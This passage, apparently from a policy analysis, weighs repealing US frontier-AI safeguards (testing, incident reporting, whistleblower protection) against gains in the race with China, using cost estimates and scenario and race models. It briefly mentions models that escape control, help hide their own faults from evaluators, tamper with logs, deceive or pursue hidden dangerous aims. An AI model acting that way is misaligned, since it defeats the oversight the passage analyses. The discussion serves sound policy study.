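| Five months | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 18 months | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Three years | 5.9% | 13.4% |

The 2% yearly risk is an invented figure. Three years is a pessimistic estimate for a government that has money and wants to move fast, but it is more realistic for one that hesitates. If officials waited two years before starting a three-year rebuild, the chance over those five years would be 9.6%, even if the yearly risk didn't grow.

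These percentages overstate the risk added by losing the expertise, because even a good team would not prevent every event. If it would prevent one in five, a three-year gap would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk. That figure assumes no protection until rebuilding is complete. If protection returned steadily over the three years, the added risk would be about half as large.

Keeping the $84 million version of the centre for those three years would cost $252 million. With the one-in-five assumption and no protection during the gap, the spending would be worthwhile if the event would cause more than about $21 billion in damage. That is far above the state laws' $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, but far below the damage that people who worry about misalignment expect from a model that escapes permanently. Someone who expects only modest accidents could reasonably prefer a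 smaller centre.

### Private testers, foreign institutes and AI tools

Opponents of a large government centre can point out that others already do much of this work. The British taskforce relied on private evaluators while it built its team. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists RAND, Redwood Research and the security company Trail of Bits among the taskforce's partners. Scale AI has tested about 30 frontier models on its chemistry questions and says it could easily build similar tests for other subjects. Private organisations can also pay more and hire faster than the government.

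Outside evaluators could take over much of a government's technical work, especially writing tests. But they see only what developers agree to show them, as when OpenAI excluded its own safeguards from the METR and Redwood investigation. Scale's head of policy, whose company would benefit from doing more of the work, told FedScoop that the government still has to analyse the results and make policy decisions.

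张 reported in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that sets rules for American stockbrokers and can expel them. Its authority depends on federal law, which requires most brokers to join, and a government regulator supervises it. An AI version would need a similar law and a supervisor able to tell when the industry's tests were too easy.

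Foreign institutes are probably the best current substitute. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This shows that a foreign team can find problems in American models. It doesn't prove that the American testers are worse, because they may have found weaknesses that the companies did not publish. A foreign team has no power over an American company and could lose access if the company or the US government objected. It also cannot see most American secrets, including the nuclear weapons data that some tests require.

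AI tools could shorten the time it takes to rebuild government expertise. Models can already write test programs and read transcripts much faster than people, so a small team may soon be able to do the work of a large one. This is a strong objection to fixed estimates of how many staff a government needs. The objection is weaker if misalignment is the main danger, because a model may share the fault it is meant to find, or help hide it. Officials can reduce this risk by using models from several developers and checking a sample of the results by hand, but they need skilled people to do that.

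None of these substitutes has a government's legal powers. Only a government can compel a company to hand over records, search its premises or order it to stop using a model. It can also combine test results with secret intelligence and negotiate binding limits with other states. In principle it could delegate some of these powers, but someone in government would still have to decide when to use them.

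CAISI has almost none of these powers. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal suggests that the White House examine whether the centre needs some of them, including the power to demand evidence after an incident, as American investigators can after a plane crash. These powers would be of little use without staff. If the SAFE AI Act became law and the centre placed five evaluators in each of six companies, their salaries and overheads would cost about $10.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, which is more than Congress now gives the whole centre.

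## What deregulation is said to gain against a rival

In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he also said that winning would help address the technology's risks. If he is right, deregulation protects the country from a rival and may eventually make AI safer.

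### The case for fewer rules

The administration has argued along these lines since its first week. Trump's January 2025 order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". David Sacks, then his AI adviser, wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In June 2026, after leaving the post, Sacks warned that America could lose its lead of only six to nine months by overregulating, Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

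The argument for deregulation is more persuasive when a country's lead is short, because a two-month delay matters much more to a country that is six months ahead than to one that is five years ahead. American rules also do little to make Chinese models safer. If both countries are likely to build equally dangerous systems, a rule that slows only one of them may change which country builds such a system first without making it less likely that one is built.

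Developers made similar points in their 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes at length. OpenAI wrote that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies would save money if they got their way, but they could still be right about the delay.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is common among people who accept some regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" based on experience with other digital technologies. He thinks a federal AI law could help consumers and industry if it overrides state laws. Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), in *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups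 and helping China*, count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which at least 145 became law. They argue that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford the lawyers needed to comply.

Some experts who worry about catastrophe are also sceptical of strict rules. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, experts judged 11 kinds of policy by how well they would encourage developers to reduce the risk. They rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest, though they were not very optimistic about any of the 11. These ratings support the case against licensing, but they are weaker support for repealing incident-reporting duties or whistleblower protections, which encourage disclosure.

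Abiri, a law professor who opposes deregulation, argues that the case for it assumes that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that the lead will make the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions, but some of his evidence is weak.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence on America's lead over China comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

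These figures exaggerate how far China caught up. Once two models can answer nearly every question on a test, their scores converge even if one of them is much better at harder work. Votes on ordinary questions are also a poor guide to which model can carry out a research project. More recent estimates give the gap in months, which is more useful for judging how much a delay would matter.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
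|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | June 2026 | The United States and China | 6 to 9 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | October 2026 | Open-weight and leading models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher | December 2026 | The best open-weight model and the best public closed models | About 3 months |

Epoch AI's estimate is in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka's is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The three estimates measure different things, so the table doesn't show that the American lead halved in 2026. The estimates also leave out unreleased models.

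A country with a three-month lead may keep it for years if its rival improves at the same speed. Abiri shows that rivals soon match any level of ability the leader reaches, but they can do that without overtaking the leader. The competitive case for deregulation depends on whether removing a rule would lengthen the lead.

How much a regulatory delay shortens the American lead depends on how the follower catches up. Suppose a Chinese company matches each American model three months after its release, mainly by studying it. If a rule delays the American release by a month, the Chinese version also arrives a month later and the lead is still three months. If the Chinese company works independently, the lead falls to two months. In that case, a rule that permanently slowed American research by 5% would eventually be worse than a single one-month delay, because the lead would shrink by about 18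 days every year.

Abiri gives good reasons to think catching up is easy. Researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and computing gets cheaper. The price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, to China's $9.3 billion. If an advantage of that size produces a lead of only months, repealing a few reporting duties probably won't add much to it.

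The best reply is that AI could make a small lead grow. Suppose the leader builds a model that triples the speed of its research, and the follower needs three more months to match it. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in nine. A gap of that size might be decisive, particularly in hacking or weapons research. But AI systems would then be doing most of the leader's research, which is when a misaligned model could do the most damage.

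### What reporting costs a frontier developer

The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the estimate was far too low.

They may be right, since agencies often guess at such figures. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, cites a government review that found both overestimates and underestimates. He instead asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer at a company covered by the rule. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok estimated 380, and ChatGPT's estimate of 280 was below the official figure. Rinehart accepts that these answers are not definitive, and they are weak evidence because the chatbots have no experience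 of filing such reports. He also quotes the head of a cryptocurrency company who expected to spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

Even the highest of these figures is small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $815,500 is 0.16% of that revenue. Claude's figure of 1,140 hours is a little over half a year of one person's work.

Staff shortages are a more serious concern than money. If the few engineers who can answer a regulator's questions would otherwise be improving the model, 333 hours of their time are worth much more than 333 hours of a lawyer's. The company may also need those engineers for its own safety work. A good rule would therefore require records that the company already keeps.

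These estimates are for a reporting rule. They don't include the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 or the cost of waiting for permission to release a model. Under a licensing rule, that wait could easily cost more than the paperwork.

### The 17% overhead and other large figures

Much larger cost estimates appear in the public debate. Richardson and Tanenblatt write that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. The figure goes back to a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, helped write for the European Commission on the first draft of the European Union's AI Act.

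The think tank CEPS explains in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% overhead applies only to "high-risk" systems, and only when the company meets none of the requirements already. In the draft Act, high-risk uses included software that assesses students. CEPS assumed that about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, so the average overhead across all AI spending would be at most 0.10 × 17%, or 1.7%.

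The larger number, 17%, spread through a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which Mueller announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. CEPS objected that the report had applied the 17% to all AI investment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller replied that his figures included the cost of a quality management system, and that the dispute depended on how many systems would count as high-risk. He had a point about the uncertainty. His report put 35% of the economy by value in high-risk sectors, and if 35% of AI spending were affected, the average overhead would be about 6%. But neither the 17% nor the 6% measures the cost of frontier safety rules, because the EU added its duties for general-purpose models after the 2021 draft.

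Richardson and Tanenblatt's most striking example is PerceptIn, a company that made self-driving shuttles. They write that it budgeted $10,000 to comply with America's AI rules, spent more than $344,000 per project and later went out of business. Both figures come from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Wu and Liu, who were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. The $10,000 was the budget for a pilot project in a European city, which ended up costing $200,000, and the $344,000 is an average per deployment project. The paper's other two detailed examples are a test site in China and a permit in Japan, so none concerns an American AI law.

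The claim that higher compliance costs can turn a startup's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss also comes from Wu and Liu, who simulated a company with $2 million in revenue whose fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. For a developer just large enough to face the heavier duties in California and New York, the extra $400,000 would be 0.08% of revenue.

PerceptIn's experience in Europe is still a useful warning. The company had set aside 20 working days for the city's questions and needed 400, because each answer led to more questions. A frontier developer could have the same trouble with a licensing office that had no clear standard for a safe model. Wu and Liu blame the delay on the lack of standard rules and recommend an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Their evidence supports a single clear rulebook much better than it supports having no rules.

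| Cost claim | Rules it concerns | A cost of frontier safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 333 hours a year per company | Commerce Department's reporting rule | Yes |
| 1,140 hours in the first year | The same rule, as estimated by a chatbot | Yes, but weak evidence |
| 17% overhead | High-risk systems in the EU's 2021 draft | No |
| $344,000 per project | Permits for self-driving shuttles | No |
| Nearly $16,000 a year for a small business | California's privacy and cybersecurity rules | No |
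| $22 billion to $35 billion over ten years | California's privacy risk assessments and automated decision rules | No |

The last row combines two of Rinehart's calculations from a study that California commissioned. The total is large because the rules could apply to tens of thousands of businesses, most of which will never train a frontier model. Those costs may be a good reason to simplify privacy and hiring laws, but they are irrelevant to SB 53.

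If these costs are the reason for preemption, federal proposals have often targeted the wrong laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, explains that the draft Great American AI Act would override state rules on developing models but not state rules on using them. It would suspend much of the frontier safety law, on which the three states largely agree, and keep the hiring rules that Richardson and Tanenblatt complain about. The Justice Department chose a target that better fits their complaint in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which requires impact assessments for tools such as hiring software. The court blocked enforcement of the act.

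### Whether good rules can speed developers up

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, which is a stronger claim than that safety rules impose little burden. His examples mostly come from other industries, and they apply to frontier AI less well than he suggests.

In the British "regulatory sandbox", new financial companies test products under supervision. Participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. A sandbox gives companies a quicker and more flexible route through existing rules, so its success is evidence for flexible supervision, but not for adding duties where there were none. Some of the difference may also come from the regulator choosing promising companies to take part.

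Another example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which Abiri credits with helping to create Tesla. That rule created demand for a product, which a duty to report a misaligned model does not do, although customers may eventually pay more for agents they can trust. He also points to faster drug approvals after 1992, but those depended on extra reviewers. He cites a survey on investors' desire for clear rules, but it concerns digital assets, not AI. He concedes that some rules do great harm, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

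His evidence shows that regulation doesn't have to slow an industry down, but not that a particular AI rule would impose no burden. A better reason to expect little delay is that testing is the only one of the five safeguards that routinely delays a model.

Having no settled rules can also cause delay, as Anthropic and OpenAI found when the government held back their models in the summer of 2026. A fixed 30-day test might have been less disruptive.

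### China's own rules

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, although the claim that rules handicap America assumes that China has fewer of them. Companies that offer such services to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". Abiri reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months. That is longer than any test period proposed in the United States.

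The delay seems to have been unusually long. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese officials had also made their own concessions to competitiveness, dropping a general licensing requirement from the draft rules to support the industry.

China's example shows that a country can require approval for public AI services and stay within months of the leader. It doesn't show how much rules on training or internal use would slow a country down, because the Chinese rules apply only to services for the public. It also doesn't show that China has protected itself against misalignment, since testing whether a chatbot repeats forbidden political views is unlikely to reveal whether an agent will tamper with its logs. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) notes that China continues to pursue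 its own AI governance while Congress remains divided.

### What would make American developers faster

If safety rules cause little delay, something else must be limiting developers. RAND asked people what they would do about such limits in *Two Moonshots*, an exercise where participants advise the president during an imagined crisis. In the first part, they learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that broadly matches human ability, within 12 months. In the second, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

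*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on an exercise RAND ran six times, in which participants debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The key findings include no proposal to repeal safety rules, though they may omit ideas that only a few participants raised. The United States also had few binding safety rules to repeal at the time.

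The deregulation participants asked for was of energy. A company that waits six months for an electricity connection loses more time than one that waits 30 days for a safety test, and it learns nothing from the wait about whether its model is safe. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls energy capacity key to faster AI progress and American competitiveness.

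The participants also wanted government officials who could quickly check technical claims, because they had to judge whether China could meet its deadline and whether the American company had built AGI. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, lists reliable technical verification among the themes across the six runs. Weakening the government's testing centre would make such verification harder.

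Several groups that want America to stay ahead make similar distinctions. In its submission on the Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (IFP) asked for more data centres, more skilled immigrants, better export controls and more government capacity to evaluate models. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* recommends removing rules at important bottlenecks while keeping the government's attention on national security threats from frontier models. An administration could follow most of this advice without changing any of the five safeguards.

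### Whether a lead makes the country safer

A lead can improve security. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, American defenders have about that long to use the closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them. A 30-day government test that also kept the model from those defenders would take about a sixth of a six-month window. This is a fair objection to the part of Executive Order 14409 that puts government testing before access for trusted partners.

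A longer lead might also discourage an attack. Abiri cites the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. This argument is less convincing if the lead is only a few months. A rival that expects to fall permanently behind may instead act while it still can.

Abiri responds that a race gives adversaries the same dangerous tools a few months later, since they can copy or steal what the leader builds. He is probably right that poor security can erase a lead, but he overstates the case. He cites a leak of Meta's Llama 3, but the news report in his footnote dates from March 2023 and is about the first Llama model, which Meta had already shared with outside researchers. That leak is weak evidence of how well a company can protect a model it keeps to itself. His longer-term argument relies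 partly on the fictional scenario *AI 2027*.

The participants in *Two Moonshots* faced the same crisis with the same briefing, but disagreed about how much a lead was worth and which danger mattered most. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety would give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

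### Spending a lead on safety

The best argument for speed starts from the premise that misalignment is the main danger. A company six months ahead of a careless rival can stop to investigate a strange result, but a company only one week ahead can't, because the rival will go ahead anyway. A careful leader should therefore build up its lead now and use the extra time later, when its models become dangerous.

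A company may get more safety research from each month of its lead by using that month later. Abiri describes the view that researchers can solve alignment only by experimenting on the most advanced models, which don't exist yet. Those models may also speed up the research. If AI lets a safety team do five months of work in one, a company that gives up a month of its lead now for a poor test loses five months' worth of safety research later. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to models that deceive and cheat, and still struggle to fix them. This shows that access to a model isn't enough to fix it, but researchers may still need access to the more advanced ones.

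The main difficulty is that the leading company has to see a reason to slow down. If its model has a hidden dangerous aim, the company may use its whole lead to move further ahead. It would discover such an aim through tests, incident reports and warnings from employees. A required test also uses some of the lead for safety, but earlier and at a time the government chooses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a three-month lead and a dangerous model. Without safeguards, it has a 20% chance of noticing the danger and, if it does, a 50% chance of pausing for as long as its lead allows. The average pause is then 3 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.3 months. The table compares this case with two sets of safeguards that each use up half a month of the lead.

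| Situation | Lead left | Chance of noticing | Average pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3 months | 20% | 0.30 months |
| Good safeguards | 2.5 months | 60% | 0.75 months |
| A weak test | 2.5 months | 22% | 0.28 months |

In this example, the good safeguards would still be worth having if they used up almost two months of the three-month lead. The weak test does slightly more harm than good, which counts against mandating a delay for a weak test but not against safeguards that take up none of the lead. A whistleblower law that raised the chance of noticing a problem from 20% to 22% would lengthen the average pause.

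A company may also notice a problem and not pause. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had warning signs that its leaders did not understand, and more time would have helped only if somebody had recognised the need to use it.

Another problem with relying on a national lead is that a company decides whether to pause by looking at its nearest competitor, which may be another American company only weeks behind. If the United States is three months ahead of China but its two best companies are two weeks apart, the leader can pause for only two weeks before the other passes it. To use the remaining two and a half months, both would have to stop together. They could agree to this, but an agreement between competitors may be hard to enforce and could raise antitrust questions. A binding rule for every frontier developer would solve this problem, but deregulation removes rules of this kind.

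In September 2026 the leaders of several companies said they wanted to use some of this time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Others, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, played down the danger. Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September he said America was "leading by a lot" and that he would never stifle the technology's growth. If the lead is as large as he believes, the country can pause and still stay ahead, but his policy gives nobody the job of deciding when to pause.

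## Weighing the losses against the gains

A government has to decide whether to repeal a safeguard before it knows which danger is the main one, so it needs a way to weigh a gain in one scenario against a loss in another.

### The break-even probability

The simplest calculation allows only two scenarios. In the rivalry scenario, repeal brings a gain, G, because American developers move faster. In the misalignment scenario, it brings a loss, C, because people are less likely to notice and stop a dangerous model. If p is the chance of the misalignment scenario, repeal does more good than harm when

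(1 − p)·G > p·C

The expected losses and gains are equal at the break-even probability, p = G/(G + C). With G = 1 and C = 9, it is 10%. Someone who puts the chance of the misalignment scenario at 5% should then support repeal, and someone at 15% should oppose it.

C is the damage a misaligned model would do, multiplied by the amount by which repeal raises the probability of that damage. G likewise depends on how much repeal improves the chance of winning. Suppose that losing to China and losing control of AI would be equally bad, and that repeal lowers the chance of losing to China from 30% to 29.8% in the rivalry scenario but raises the chance of losing control from 40% to 42% in the misalignment scenario. C is then ten times G, and the break-even probability is about 9%. If the safeguard were so weak that repeal raised the chance of losing control by only 0.1 percentage points, the break-even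 probability would be 67%. A weak safeguard can therefore be worth repealing even if the danger it addresses is enormous.

### Four scenarios

Both dangers could be serious at once, or neither could. The next example allows for this, with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Probability | Gain from repeal | Loss from repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry binds | 0.45 | 2 | 0 |
| Misalignment binds | 0.10 | 0 | C |
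| Both bind | 0.15 | 0.5 | C |
| Neither binds | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0 |

If misalignment and international rivalry are both serious dangers, either could ruin the outcome. Repealing AI rules then gains less than it would if rivalry were the only serious danger, because a lead is worth less to a country that may lose control of its own systems. If neither danger is serious, repeal saves companies some money and changes little else.

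The expected gain is 0.45 × 2 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.2, or 1.035. The expected loss is 0.25 × C, since misalignment binds in two scenarios with a combined probability of 0.25. The expected gain from repeal therefore exceeds the expected loss only if C is below about 4.1.

| Change to the example | Repeal pays if C is below |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| The gain when neither binds doubles to 0.4 | 4.4 |
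| The gain when both bind rises to 2 | 5.0 |
| The gain when rivalry binds doubles to 4 | 7.7 |
| Both misalignment probabilities halve, and rivalry alone rises to 0.575 | 10.0 |
| Misalignment alone rises to 0.20, and rivalry alone falls to 0.35 | 2.4 |
| All gains are a tenth as large | 0.4 |

The gains in the last two scenarios hardly affect the result, which depends mostly on the gain when rivalry binds, the combined chance that misalignment binds, and C. The last row has the largest effect, and it is also realistic. Testing that holds back a model for a month could easily cost a developer ten times as much as a reporting duty that takes a few weeks of one person's time. The same estimate of the danger can therefore support both repealing a compulsory delay and keeping a reporting rule.

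People who distrust invented probabilities can use the minimax-regret rule instead. A choice's regret in a scenario is how much worse its result is than the best available result in that scenario, and they pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 2 for keeping the safeguard, which occurs when rivalry binds, and C for repealing it. The rule therefore favours keeping the safeguard whenever C is above 2, whereas the expected-value calculation favours keeping it only when C is above 4.1, so the two methods disagree if C is 3, for example.

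The rule's weakness is that it ignores probability. With C at 3, it would favour keeping the safeguard even if the chance of misalignment were one in a million. The rule is more useful for finding compromises. A government might let its evaluators monitor a model from the first day of internal use without making the company wait. If this brought three-quarters of the gain from repeal but only a quarter of the loss, it would be the best option by both methods. Its worst regret would be 0.75, and its expected value would be about 0.59, compared with 0.29 for repeal and 0 for keeping the safeguard.

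### Estimates of the chance of misalignment

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026). But he rated the risk from existing models as low (ZMINA, *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reports. Paul Christiano, who in July headed AI safety at the US government's testing centre, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He said so when he announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

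Other specialists have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough.

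OpenAI has not published a probability, but it has conceded that the problem is unsolved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a second post in which the company admitted it did not yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely. Both sides can cite Pachocki's post, because he also argued that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences.

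These personal estimates give the chance of extinction, but the four-scenario example uses the chance that misalignment binds. If 40% of the scenarios in which misalignment binds end in extinction, Hubinger's 10% corresponds to a 25% chance that it binds, the figure used in the example, and Dalrymple's 5% to a 12.5% chance. Using 12.5% instead of 25% raises the limit on C from 4.1 to 10. The 40% is only an assumption. Both men were also talking about AI in general, so their figures may include misuse.

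Sceptics can fairly object that nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, and nobody can check whether the forecasters' earlier predictions of extinction were accurate. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, which may push the estimates up, while employees with shares in an AI company have a financial reason to play the danger down. The estimates also vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher.

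A government that repeals a safeguard acts as if the chance of misalignment were below the break-even probability, even if it refuses to estimate that chance. It does not need an exact figure, only a judgement about whether the chance is above or below break-even. For a cheap safeguard, the break-even probability is very low.

Scepticism about powerful AI also weakens the argument for deregulation. A sceptic might expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary security and product rules to work. That would make misalignment less likely to bind, but it would also make a decisive Chinese lead less likely. If the sceptic assigns a probability of 0.85 to neither danger binding, 0.10 to rivalry alone, 0.02 to misalignment alone and 0.03 to both, repeal is worthwhile only if C is below 7.7. That limit is less than double the earlier one, although the chance that misalignment binds is four-fifths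 lower.

### When racing raises the danger

These calculations use fixed probabilities, but a government may make misalignment more likely by joining a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen even if nobody wants a disaster.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

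Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so it loses ε/n. Teams lower their safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = μ/(e·n), or choose full safety if this gives 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

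The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three cases, with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, information about competitors' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leading team that knows a competitor is close behind will take fewer precautions in order to stay ahead. This looks like an argument against making companies reveal what they are building.

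A later model weakens that argument. In the original, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and m is the race's decisiveness. With a score advantage of 0.2, the leader wins about 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

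When states learn each other's capabilities, they may cut safety if they are close together or compete less if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, unless the race is highly decisive, the second effect is stronger and public information is therefore safer than private information. They give the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it did not know how far Germany had progressed. Albert Einstein later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail.

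Neither model matches a safeguard exactly, because a company can report to its own government without informing its competitors. The models are some reason to be cautious about publishing how close the companies are to one another, but not to withhold that information from officials.

Information about the danger may slow a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to accelerate development. Both accelerate if they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risk, even when both would be better off holding back. If they think the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their choices depend on the risk they perceive, so a government that has dismantled its means of detecting misalignment may race because it underestimates the danger.

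*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two companies that can race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. They race if the shared risk of disaster is low and hold back to protect their own profits if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint becomes harder when companies can hide their internal models for a while, because a company that starts racing can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. This is another reason for governments to ask companies about internal use, although the competitor would also need some assurance based on what governments learned.

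*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has the most dramatic results. It models the period between AI that can automate programming for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down only partly and the risk falls by much less. These numbers are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The common rule also does not account for what customers lose by waiting more than four extra years.

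Even a small effect on the race can make repeal a net loss. In the four-scenario example with C at 3, repeal has an expected value of 0.29. Suppose repeal also makes companies race harder, which moves one percentage point of probability from the scenario where neither danger binds to the one where both do. Repeal then does more harm than good if having both dangers bind is worse than having neither bind by more than about 26 units, or 13 times the gain when rivalry binds. Anyone who takes misalignment seriously would put the difference far above that. However, repealing a minor reporting duty probably changes the race very little. The effect matters more for rules that limit every company's speed at once.

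Evidence from real people is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices came partly from what their opponent did and from fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that similar pressure could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

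### Comparing the five safeguards

The gain and loss from repeal differ for each safeguard. The table compares them on four tests, using the evidence from the earlier sections.

| Safeguard | What it is best placed to detect | Whether the others depend on it | Time to restore it | Cost in a rivalry scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Trends across competitors' unreleased models | Slightly | Months to two years, though some records are lost for good | Weeks of delay for each model if the developer must wait |
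| Incident reporting | Failures with no public victim | Slightly, because incidents show what to test for | Months, though unreported incidents may stay unknown | Some staff time |
| Whistleblower protection | What managers conceal | Slightly, because it discourages false reports | Months for the law, years for employees' trust | Very little if secrets go to a secure office |
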